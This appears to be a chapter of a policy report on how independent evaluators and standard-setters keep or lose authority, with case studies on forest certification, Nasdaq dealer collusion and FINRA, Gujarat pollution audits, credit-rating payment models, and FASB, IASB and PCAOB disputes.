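The FSC had certified 171.4 million hectares of forest, 7.4% more than a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). PEFC had about 296 million certified hectares in September 2025, according to its *Publications*. The combined total of about 467 million hectares counts some forests twice because their owners hold both certificates.

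The size of the forest area certified by both FSC and PEFC is uncertain. In 2016 the two bodies agreed to publish joint estimates of it. The mid-2020 figure was about 95 million hectares, according to BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC*. Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area* gives about 1.5% of the world's forests, or roughly 60 million hectares.

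| Source for the overlap | Forest with both certificates | Forest with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| FSC and PEFC, mid-2020 | 95 million ha | About 372 million ha |
| Textile Exchange, 2024 | About 60 million ha | About 407 million ha |

Adding the two totals therefore overstates the certified area by between 15% and 26%. Both schemes stopped accepting Russian wood after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may partly explain why the overlap fell and why the combined area is smaller than in mid-2017, when PEFC (2018) reported 431.4 million hectares with at least one certificate.

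The balance between PEFC and the FSC has hardly changed since 2012. PROFOR's figures for December of that year were 242 million hectares for PEFC and 146 million for the FSC, so PEFC had 62% of the total before any correction for overlap. It now has 63%. More than half of its area, 161 million hectares, is in North America, according to PEFC (2026), and without SFI it would be smaller than the FSC.

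These shares are a poor measure of which scheme is winning because they overlap. In 2024, more than a third of FSC-certified forest was also certified by PEFC. An owner with both certificates can sell to any customer, and can later drop the more demanding one and still be certified. The FSC also loses forests for political reasons. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, reports that the state of Hesse decided to withdraw more than 340,000 hectares of its forest from FSC certification.

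### The missing eighths

American securities dealers faced no rival standard. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which they had organised in 1939 under a 1938 law, supervised their trade. In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic stock market that grew into the country's second largest. The NASD owned the market and also policed the dealers who traded on it.

A Nasdaq dealer quotes a bid, the price at which it will buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which it will sell one. The gap between the best bid and the best ask in the market, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. In the early 1990s most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If dealers used only the even eighths ($20, $20.25, $20.50 and so on), the smallest possible spread was 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared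 with $125 if dealers used every eighth.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them, including Apple. Trading activity and other factors that normally affect spreads could not explain this, and Christie and Schultz raised the possibility of tacit collusion, in which dealers keep spreads wide without an explicit agreement.

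Several national newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using many more odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads in these stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day.

In *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, Godek (1996) disputed the charge of collusion. He pointed instead to preference trading, in which a broker sends its customers' orders to a particular dealer even if another dealer is quoting a better price. The chosen dealer matches the best price in the market. A dealer who narrows its quotes therefore wins few extra orders, so wide spreads can survive without collusion. This is a good reason not to infer collusion from prices alone, but it does not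 readily explain why quotes changed so quickly after the newspaper reports. Innocent dealers might also have changed their quotes to avoid a lawsuit, but only if they could afford narrower spreads.

The SEC had better evidence because its staff questioned traders under oath and reviewed thousands of hours of their recorded phone calls. In August 1996 it reported that dealers had followed a shared convention. If a dealer's own bid and ask for a stock were at least 75 cents apart, the dealer quoted that stock only in even eighths. Before May 1994, more than 80% of the domestic stocks on Nasdaq's main list fitted the convention. Some dealers who broke it received harassing calls or found that others would not trade with them. The SEC, like the Justice Department, did not find that all the dealers had made an express agreement.

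### What the association knew

The NASD could have acted years earlier. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the convention, which one member called an "ethic", and decided it was a matter for a dealers' trade association. In June 1992 an executive wrote a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, and recommended that the NASD protect those dealers from harassment. Senior management received the memo but did not open an investigation.

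When Christie and Schultz published their results, the NASD publicly denied the problem, asked dealers and listed companies for support, and sponsored research to discredit the study. It was used to having some control over research it paid for. The SEC found that one agreement with an outside economist allowed the NASD to stop publication for $1,000.

The structure of the NASD made this response likely. Market-making firms held a majority or a large share of the seats on its board and dominated its important committees. Its staff needed approval from a committee of industry members to bring a disciplinary case. The NASD energetically enforced its rules against firms whose rapid trading through an automatic system for small orders the market makers disliked, but it was much slower to act against the market makers themselves.

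A dealer "backs away" when it refuses to trade at its own quoted price. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought six formal cases for backing away against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included most of the larger dealers. In 1995 it brought 13. The SEC says the NASD made backing away a priority after learning that the Commission was worried about it.

### From the NASD to FINRA

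The SEC opened a formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994. In November the NASD's board appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former US senator, to review how the association governed itself, excluding the matters the SEC was investigating. In September 1995 the committee recommended putting the market and the regulatory work into separate subsidiaries, with public representatives holding at least half the seats on every board. The NASD adopted most of this plan, and the SEC temporarily approved the new division of responsibilities in its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996).

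In August 1996 the SEC decided the plan needed to go further. It censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The association promised to protect its staff's regulatory decisions from members' commercial interests. It also committed $100 million over five years, on top of its 1995 spending, to better surveillance and more enforcement and inspection staff.

Nasdaq later separated from the NASD altogether, and the SEC approved the rule changes this required (SEC, 2006). In July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm that supervised brokerage firms, forming the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The merger also benefited firms that had belonged to both bodies, because they no longer had to deal with two overlapping sets of rules and inspectors.

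| | NASD before 1996 | NASD after the 1996 settlement | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Member firms had a majority | Non-industry majority | More public than industry governors |
| Link to Nasdaq | Owned and regulated it | Ran it through a separate subsidiary | Does not own it |
| Decision to bring a disciplinary case | Committees of industry members | Staff, without those committees | Staff |
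| Hearing of cases | Committees of industry members | Professional hearing officer presides, industry members form the majority | Industry members still sit on some panels |

### FINRA's money and its critics

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit body that oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals. Of its $1.66 billion in operating revenue in 2025, 60% came from regulatory fees on member firms, 23% from charges for services such as registration and exams, and 17% from work for other regulators. Firms pay FINRA but cannot choose a more lenient regulator, because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it.

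FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million, about 4% of FINRA's revenue. FINRA may spend this money only on specified purposes, such as investor education, and only with the approval of its board or the board's finance committee. It therefore has little financial reason to impose fines.

The SEC examines FINRA's work and oversees its budget and governance. FINRA must file new fees and rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits the SEC's oversight.

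Some critics think FINRA is too close to its members. A law firm counted 431 FINRA disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Cases have fallen steadily over the past decade. In 2025 FINRA also returned $150 million to member firms, about twice what it collected in fines, and offered its staff voluntary redundancy.

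FINRA replies that it is a non-profit that aims to break even, and that high trading volumes had brought in more fees than it expected. It says it now helps firms correct problems informally before they grow. It also cites its members' expertise and says it costs taxpayers nothing. The number of cases alone cannot settle this argument, because it would fall whether firms behaved better or FINRA looked less hard. A more useful test would be whether outside inspectors, such as the SEC's, find serious violations that FINRA missed.

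Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. Defenders usually reply that the SEC supervises FINRA closely enough to keep the final say. More SEC control would partly address both criticisms, but it would also weaken the case for having an industry-funded regulator, since the SEC would be doing more of the work.

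### Did the incumbents give up only what they had to?

In the self-regulation model, an industry body concedes just enough to keep the government out. The NASD's timing fits this well. It left the pricing convention alone for four years, then reviewed its governance and began enforcing rules it had neglected once the SEC was investigating. The SEC asked for more than the NASD first offered. The dealers lost control of the board but kept an industry-funded regulator in which their representatives still had a large role.

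The model fits less well before 1994. If the NASD had anticipated the government's response, it would have acted in 1990 and avoided the investigation. Its leaders may have thought the SEC was unlikely to intervene. The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. Without the Christie and Schultz study, it might have taken longer to look closely.

The model also predicts that an industry body will relax when the threat fades. FINRA's falling number of cases is consistent with that, but its board still has a public majority three decades after the scandal. Enforcement can decline quietly, a few cases at a time, whereas returning control of the board to the industry would require a formal change that FINRA would have to file with the SEC and defend in public.

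In forestry, the threat came from buyers. The coordination model predicts that an incumbent will improve its own standard before a big gatekeeper acts, but SFI brought other interests onto its board only in 2000, after Home Depot had announced its preference for certified wood. The late response did not shut SFI out, since Home Depot now accepts its certificates too. Between 2008 and 2016 SFI kept adding rules, but often ones that cost its members little. SFI seems to want to remain credible at the least cost to its members, although some of the low-cost rules may also be good ones.

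Neither case is a strict test of the prediction, because whatever an incumbent conceded before the pressure stopped will look like just enough to stop it. The prediction also doesn't account for a company like Irving, which accepted a stricter standard than most of its competitors did and had commercial reasons to do so.

How much each response costs an incumbent, and whether it succeeds, depends largely on who controls the evidence and what the gatekeeper will accept.

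| Response | Cost to the incumbent | When it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold evidence | Low at first, higher if the facts come out | The independent body has no other source | Boiler owners who would not shut down for an inspection |
| Sue or lobby | Legal and political expense, unwelcome attention | A court or legislature is sympathetic and opponents are weak | Companies over the investment credit |
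| Found a rival standard | Running the scheme and making it strict enough for buyers | Large buyers accept either certificate | SFI and PEFC |
| Join the new body | The cost of compliance and less control over the rules | Customers reward the stricter standard and the body gives the firm a voice | Irving in the US Northeast |
| Reform its own body | Board seats, money and stricter enforcement | The public authority would rather supervise than do the work itself | The NASD |

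## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A firm can also accept an outside evaluator and keep much of its influence by choosing and paying that evaluator. Even if the firm doesn't own or direct the evaluator, it can hire a different one the next year.

### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a plant is breaking a pollution limit. Let R be the profit from future work that the auditor would lose by reporting this, and B any bribe the plant offers. If someone discovers a false report, which happens with probability p, the auditor loses L, for example the value of its licence. A false report pays if

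R + B > pL.

With invented numbers, let the future work be worth 10,000 rupees and the licence 150,000. The table gives the bribe a plant would need to offer:

| | 2% chance of discovery | 20% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The plant chooses its auditor | None | More than 20,000 |
| An outside body assigns the auditor | More than 3,000 | More than 30,000 |

In the top left-hand box, the auditor lies even without a bribe, because losing the firm's business would cost more than the expected penalty of 3,000. Assigning the auditor removes the value of repeat business, but the firm can still bribe the auditor cheaply. Checking the auditor's work makes bribery more expensive.

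The calculation leaves out reputation, which may bring more work to an auditor known for accuracy. It also assumes that false reports are deliberate, although auditors who work closely with a client for years may adopt the client's views without noticing.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

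These safeguards did not work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

Working with the Board, the researchers changed the system for 233 plants, chosen at random, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Another 240 carried on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

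1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

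Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the 240 plants that hired their own auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, those auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed most plants just below the limit:

| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
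|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

At the plants that hired their own auditors, 56% of repeat measurements across all pollutants were within the limit. The auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system, this gap shrank to about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was much less likely to report a reading as compliant when it had no client to please. Better auditors therefore do not explain the change. The result also suggests that incentives could reduce any bias auditors had toward their clients.

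### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30 for plants whose waste water got no further treatment. Water pollution fell by more than air pollution, for which the difference between plants under the new system and the others was too small to distinguish from chance.

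The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of the Board's penalties. The Board closed plants, or threatened to, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit, so only the worst polluters had much reason to fear a truthful report.

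A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11. They gave reasons to think the high readings were genuine, so the larger figure may be right. Still, the evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central pool could not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

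The accuracy bonus started a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The timing suggests that the bonus had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Checks may also have mattered by themselves, because auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants that still hired their own auditor.

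The parts probably reinforce one another. An assigned auditor whose work went unchecked could take a bribe on top of the higher fee, and if clients still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. The fee also had to cover the cost of the measurements, or an honest auditor would lose money.

The experiment lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the colleges might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test what happens when polluters fund the pool and demand a say in how it works.

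### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest American rating agencies, used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

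Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P switched to charging bond issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it cannot explain why S&P caught up.

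The increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category on average, but it lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring higher fees, where it had more to earn from pleasing the issuer, or bonds with weaker credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a higher rating.

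Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. A paying client may share confidential information, so some of the higher ratings may have been better informed. That could even be why weaker bonds gained, if their issuers had more to explain. Both effects may have been present, and the 1970s data do not show which was larger.

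The Gujarat researchers could compare an auditor's reading with another taken days later. Ratings have no equivalent check, since a bond may take years to default and most never do.

### A third competitor

Many politicians and investors thought more competition would improve ratings. Fitch, a much smaller agency, provided a test when it expanded through mergers from 1997. In the typical industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its share grew faster in some industries than in others.

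In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries and found that where Fitch gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. By one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

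One explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. Another is that issuers shopped around for a lenient agency. The second explanation seems less likely for corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every bond that Fitch did.

Fitch might instead have grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn tested this by forecasting default from companies' accounts, and the forecasts were no less accurate where Fitch had a large market share. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The claim that Fitch's growth inflated ratings is therefore disputed.

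The effect of competition may also depend on which agency is the newcomer. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share.

In the forum-shopping model, users discipline a lenient certifier by trusting it less. Rules that rely on credit ratings weaken this discipline, because buyers bound by them need the rating even if they doubt it. Many pension funds, for example, could hold only investment-grade bonds, and some regulators required insurers to hold more capital against low-rated ones.

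A third rating could change a bond's status in a bond index run by the bank Lehman Brothers. Until July 2005, Lehman used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond with one investment-grade rating and one speculative rating counted as speculative. Afterwards it used the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. If Fitch rated such a bond investment grade, the index reclassified it as investment grade, even though neither Moody's nor S&P had changed its rating.

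### The proposal to assign raters

Pressure for reform grew after the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies had given top ratings to many structured products, securities that banks create by pooling loans such as mortgages and dividing the income into slices of different risk. A speech in the Congressional Record (2013) describes how a bank that did not get a triple-A rating from Moody's could take its business to Fitch or S&P.

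In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a public board choose the rating agency for each new structured product. The bank would still need a rating but could not choose the agency that gave it. The Senate passed the amendment by a large margin with support from both parties, according to *NYT and WaPo Can't Find Out About Franken Amendment*, a commentary by CEPR, a think tank that favoured the idea. The commentary adds that Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee, then arranged for the proposal to be studied first.

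Section 939F of the final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea. According to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman, the SEC then had to set up an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve investors and the public.

Supporters argued that an agency that could not lose the bank's business would have no reason to favor it. Americans for Financial Reform added in its *AFR comment to SEC re “Franken Amendment” on Credit Rating Agencies* (2011) that pursuing issuers' business had damaged the agencies' professional standards, and it asked for sweeping reform.

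The financial industry opposed the plan. In a commentary, the Center for Financial Stability, a think tank, accepted the logic of an impartial process but worried about giving government so much influence over where capital went. Politicians might investigate why particular issuers' ratings had risen or fallen. The concern was reasonable, since governments own or subsidise some of the businesses that borrow.

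A rating agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to do it well unless the board can measure quality and reward it. The board could judge quality sooner from market interest rates than from defaults, but ratings themselves influence those rates.

The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) states that the Commission took no view on the staff's findings. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the staff examined three options. The SEC could assign raters, use other payment methods to encourage accurate ratings, or modify an existing programme. That programme gave agencies the bank had not hired access to the same information as the hired agencies, so that they could publish competing ratings.

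The staff recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the options. The SEC held it in May 2013 but has not created the board. Congress had tried to make assignment the default, but the SEC could avoid it as long as it made no decision, so opponents never had to prove that another system was better.

### Who can apply pressure under each model

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market in which the audited firm did not hire the auditor directly. Even after Enron, Congress did not require American companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen testified in favour. The alternatives below therefore come mostly from related kinds of evaluation, and all of them leave somebody with influence:

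| Source of the money | Who could still apply pressure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated firm | The firm, by hiring someone else | Gujarat's original audits, credit ratings since the 1970s |
| Central pool | Whoever fills the pool or assigns the work, and firms that offer bribes | Gujarat's reformed audits |
| Compulsory levy | Whoever approves the budget, and firms that lobby to cut it | FASB and the PCAOB |
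| Insurers | Insurers competing for customers, and customers who can change insurer | Boiler inspection, IIHS crash tests |
| Philanthropy | Donors, by not renewing a grant | Some AI evaluators |
| Public budget | Legislators and ministers | The US government's crash tests |
| Users of the result | Users who would lose money from a bad result | S&P before 1974 |

A levy stops a firm from withholding its contribution when it dislikes a result, while a central pool ensures that an evaluator's fee doesn't come directly from the firm it is judging. A levy on polluters could fund Gujarat's pool, for example, but the levy would achieve little if each plant could spend its share on an auditor of its choice.

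The administrator of a pool or levy becomes powerful, so it matters who makes the appointment. An industry association in that role could choose lenient evaluators for every firm, which would be worse than letting firms choose their own if some would have chosen strict ones. Random assignment limits this risk, provided the administrator does not also control which evaluators are eligible.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because insurers gain from measuring risk accurately. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss the insurer would pay, as Britain's £100 boiler policies showed. An insurer may also ignore harm for which its customer is not liable. Crash-test funding worked better partly because American insurers paid for IIHS together, so a car maker could not punish IIHS by switching insurers.

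Donors have no contract with the evaluated firm, but they may own shares in it or have strong views about the industry. Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that financial ties other than fees can matter. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined two shareholders that together held about 23.5% of Moody's. It found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which those shareholders had important investments. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having many donors and publishing their names, although a small organisation may struggle to find more than a few.

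A publicly funded evaluator does not need to please a client or a donor, but a legislature can cut its funding if it embarrasses a favoured industry. A multi-year budget gives some protection.

Having users pay the evaluator has two problems, even though users generally want accurate information. Many people can read a published rating without paying for it, and users do not always want bad news. According to a passage quoted in *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, investors dislike downgrades, which reduce the value of bonds they already own.

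Brundage and colleagues recommend no payment model for AI auditing because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. Changing who pays would still leave AI companies in control of access to their models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to examine its next model may soften a report on the current one, even if the company has never paid it. The Gujarat plants had a milder form of this control, since they knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution filters properly that day. This is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced.

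## How independent bodies lose authority again

An independent body with its own funding can still lose authority to the firms it judges. Firms can persuade a legislature or regulator to overrule it, as American companies did over stock options in the 1990s. If a standard has force only because firms apply it, they can also switch to another. Browser makers did this with HTML, the language of web pages.

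### The stock-option dispute

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy company shares later at a price set today. Under a 1972 rule, American companies recorded a cost only if that price was below the market price on the day they granted the option. Most set the two prices equal, so the options appeared to cost nothing.

Suppose a share trades at $50 and in a year will be worth either $70 or $30, with equal probability. An option to buy it at $50 will then be worth either $20 or nothing, so it is worth about $10 today, ignoring interest. A company that gave its staff two million of these options paid them about $20 million, but under the 1972 rule it reported the same profit as if it had paid them nothing.

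In June 1993 FASB, the accounting standards board, proposed that companies estimate the value of employee stock options, disclose it in a note to the accounts for three years, and then start deducting it from profit. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* describes the reaction. The board received more than 500 letters during its deliberations, the six largest accounting firms objected jointly, and a memo for a Silicon Valley rally in March 1994 attacked FASB's seven members as "bureaucrats".

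Lyke and Shorter (2005) explained the opponents' arguments to Congress in *Stock Options*. The opponents said that shareholders bear the cost, because new shares dilute their stake, while the company pays out nothing. They also said that nobody can value an option accurately years before an employee uses it, and that start-ups depend on options because they can't afford competitive salaries. FASB answered that options were pay like any other, and that recording no cost clearly distorted profits.

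Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to overrule the board. He conceded that the board's approach "may be defensible" as abstract accounting theory but thought it would harm job creation, according to *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling* (McCormick, 1993). Companies and their auditors opposed the board, and *Lieberman (and Others) Amendment No. 1668* (Lieberman, 1994) also lists as an opponent the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members were supposed to benefit from clearer accounts.

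On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to keep its existing accounting treatment of employee stock options (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98*). It also voted 94 to 2 for Senator Carl Levin's resolution that Congress should not impair the board's objectivity by legislating accounting rules (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*). At least 84 senators voted for both. Ten days later, in a letter thanking Levin for his resolution, FASB's chairman argued that the board had "neither the mandate nor the competence" to judge the economic effects its critics predicted (Beresford, 1994).

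Neither resolution was binding, and Lieberman's bill never became law. But Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the SEC, advised FASB not to risk its future over the rule, advice he later regretted. The board gave way in December 1994. Its final standard, issued in October 1995, encouraged companies to deduct the cost of stock options but required them only to disclose it in a note. FASB later explained that the opposition had "directly threatened the existence of the FASB as an independent standard setter", in a statement quoted in Accounting Today's *Dickering Around with Stock Options*.

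The effect of threatened legislation depends on what the legislature wants. In the self-regulation model, the threat makes an industry body stricter, but in this case it made an independent board more lenient because the Senate in 1994 wanted the same outcome as the companies.

The board did keep part of its rule, so investors could now find the cost in the notes, even though almost no companies deducted it from their profits.

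### The same rule ten years later

FASB tried again after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but opposition in the House of Representatives was still strong. On 20 July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the compulsory expense to options for a company's five top officers (IAS Plus' *US House overwhelmingly approves stock options legislation* (2004)). Even for those five, companies would have had to assume that their share price did not fluctuate. In the example above, the option would be worth nothing because the share would stay at $50. Cliff Stearns, who chaired a House hearing on the rule that month, made the same objection (House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FASB Proposals on Stock Option Expensing* (2004)).

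The Senate did not pass the bill, and FASB adopted the rule on 16 December 2004, eleven and a half years after its first proposal. The SEC then gave many companies an extra six months to comply. Much had changed since the first attempt:

| | 1994 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Advised the board to retreat | Supported the rule |
| Council of Institutional Investors | Opposed | In favour |
| Companies already deducting the cost | Almost none | More than 570 |
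| International standard | None | Required companies to deduct it |
| Congress | Senate voted against the proposal | House voted to restrict it, Senate did not act |
| FASB's funding | Partly donations | Compulsory fee on listed companies |

So many things changed at once that the comparison can't show which mattered most. The SEC's support was probably essential, since it could have refused to recognise the standard. The companies that had already made the change also weakened the claim that nobody could value options.

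Links to affected firms explained much of politicians' involvement in accounting regulation, but so did political beliefs. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2020) found this in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* by comparing House members' public statements with their voting records and campaign contributions. Once the debate turned to excessive executive pay, some members joined it because they wanted to restrict that pay.

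Representative David Dreier, who sponsored one of the bills against FASB, called stock options a public policy issue rather than an accounting one. He had a point, because FASB's rule could affect how companies paid people. In a 2005 survey cited by Lyke and Shorter, 75% of senior executives said they had cut or were cutting option grants, and ordinary employees lost the most. The Congressional Budget Office, however, found little evidence that the rule would harm the economy. If a company stops offering a form of pay once investors can see its cost, the old accounting may have encouraged too much of it.

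### Six days in October 2008

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes the standards that listed companies in the European Union use. In 2008 its rules required banks to report bonds and other assets held for trading at fair value, normally the current market price. The collapse in prices during the financial crisis therefore reduced banks' profits and capital. American rules let a bank move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, but the IASB's rules did not.

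On 7 October, EU finance ministers asked for equal treatment. The IASB changed its standard on 13 October without publishing a draft for comment, according to a KPMG summary in Philstar's *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008). The trustees who oversee the IASB had agreed to suspend the usual consultation. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting, endorsed the change a day later, also without consulting the public, according to its *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*.

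Banks could backdate the move to 1 July. If a bank's bonds were worth €95 million that day and €80 million at the end of September, it could report them at the July value and leave the €15 million fall out of its trading losses. The auditor Mazars found in *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* that 11 of 12 European banks used the change and avoided €13.5 billion of losses. In a wider sample of 219 banks, about a third used it extensively.

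There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Some markets had almost stopped working, so their prices may have understated what the assets were worth, and European banks faced a stricter rule than American ones. But IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*, which summarises the IASB's own discussion, includes the objection that copying the American exception without the American rules on recording losses would not make treatment equal. A normal consultation would have given investors time to press that point.

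The IASB was vulnerable to pressure from the EU because its standards bound European companies only if the EU adopted them. The EU could also leave out parts it disliked, as it had done with IAS 39 in 2004. The IASB gave way, but by the end of October 2008 the European Commission had asked for three further changes or clarifications (IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008)). This time an IASB member, John Hill, said the board would make no more changes without proper consultation, according to The Accountant.

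American banks then won a concession too. FASB relaxed its fair-value rules in April 2009, a few weeks after members of Congress pressured it at a hearing.

### The campaign to abolish the PCAOB

An Act of Congress created the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. At the end of April 2025, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC. The vote was 30 to 22 along party lines, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). The House included the plan in a large tax bill, which allowed a year for the transfer.

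Critics of the board had three main arguments:

- Cost. The PCAOB spent about $400 million a year, mostly from a compulsory fee that SEC chairman Paul Atkins said "functions as a tax" on listed companies and brokers.
- Duplication. The SEC could already investigate auditors and punish them.
- Accountability. The PCAOB has considerable power over audit firms although it is formally a private corporation. If it became part of the SEC, the commissioners would answer directly for its decisions.

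According to the Dutch trade publication Accountancy Vanmorgen, Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, defended it mainly on practical grounds. The board had 480 inspectors with an average of 22 years' experience. They worked in more than 50 jurisdictions, often under agreements that had taken years to negotiate and would not automatically pass to the SEC. Williams warned that a new inspection programme could take years to build and that investors would be exposed in the meantime.

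The argument about cost depended on how much the SEC would do with less money. The SEC had asked for an extra $100 million for the transition, about a quarter of the PCAOB's budget. Atkins acknowledged a $300 million shortfall to a Senate committee but said the SEC "won't miss a beat" (Roland, 2025, *US SEC’s Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB*). Merging the two might save something on offices and management, but cutting costs by three-quarters would almost certainly have meant fewer inspections.

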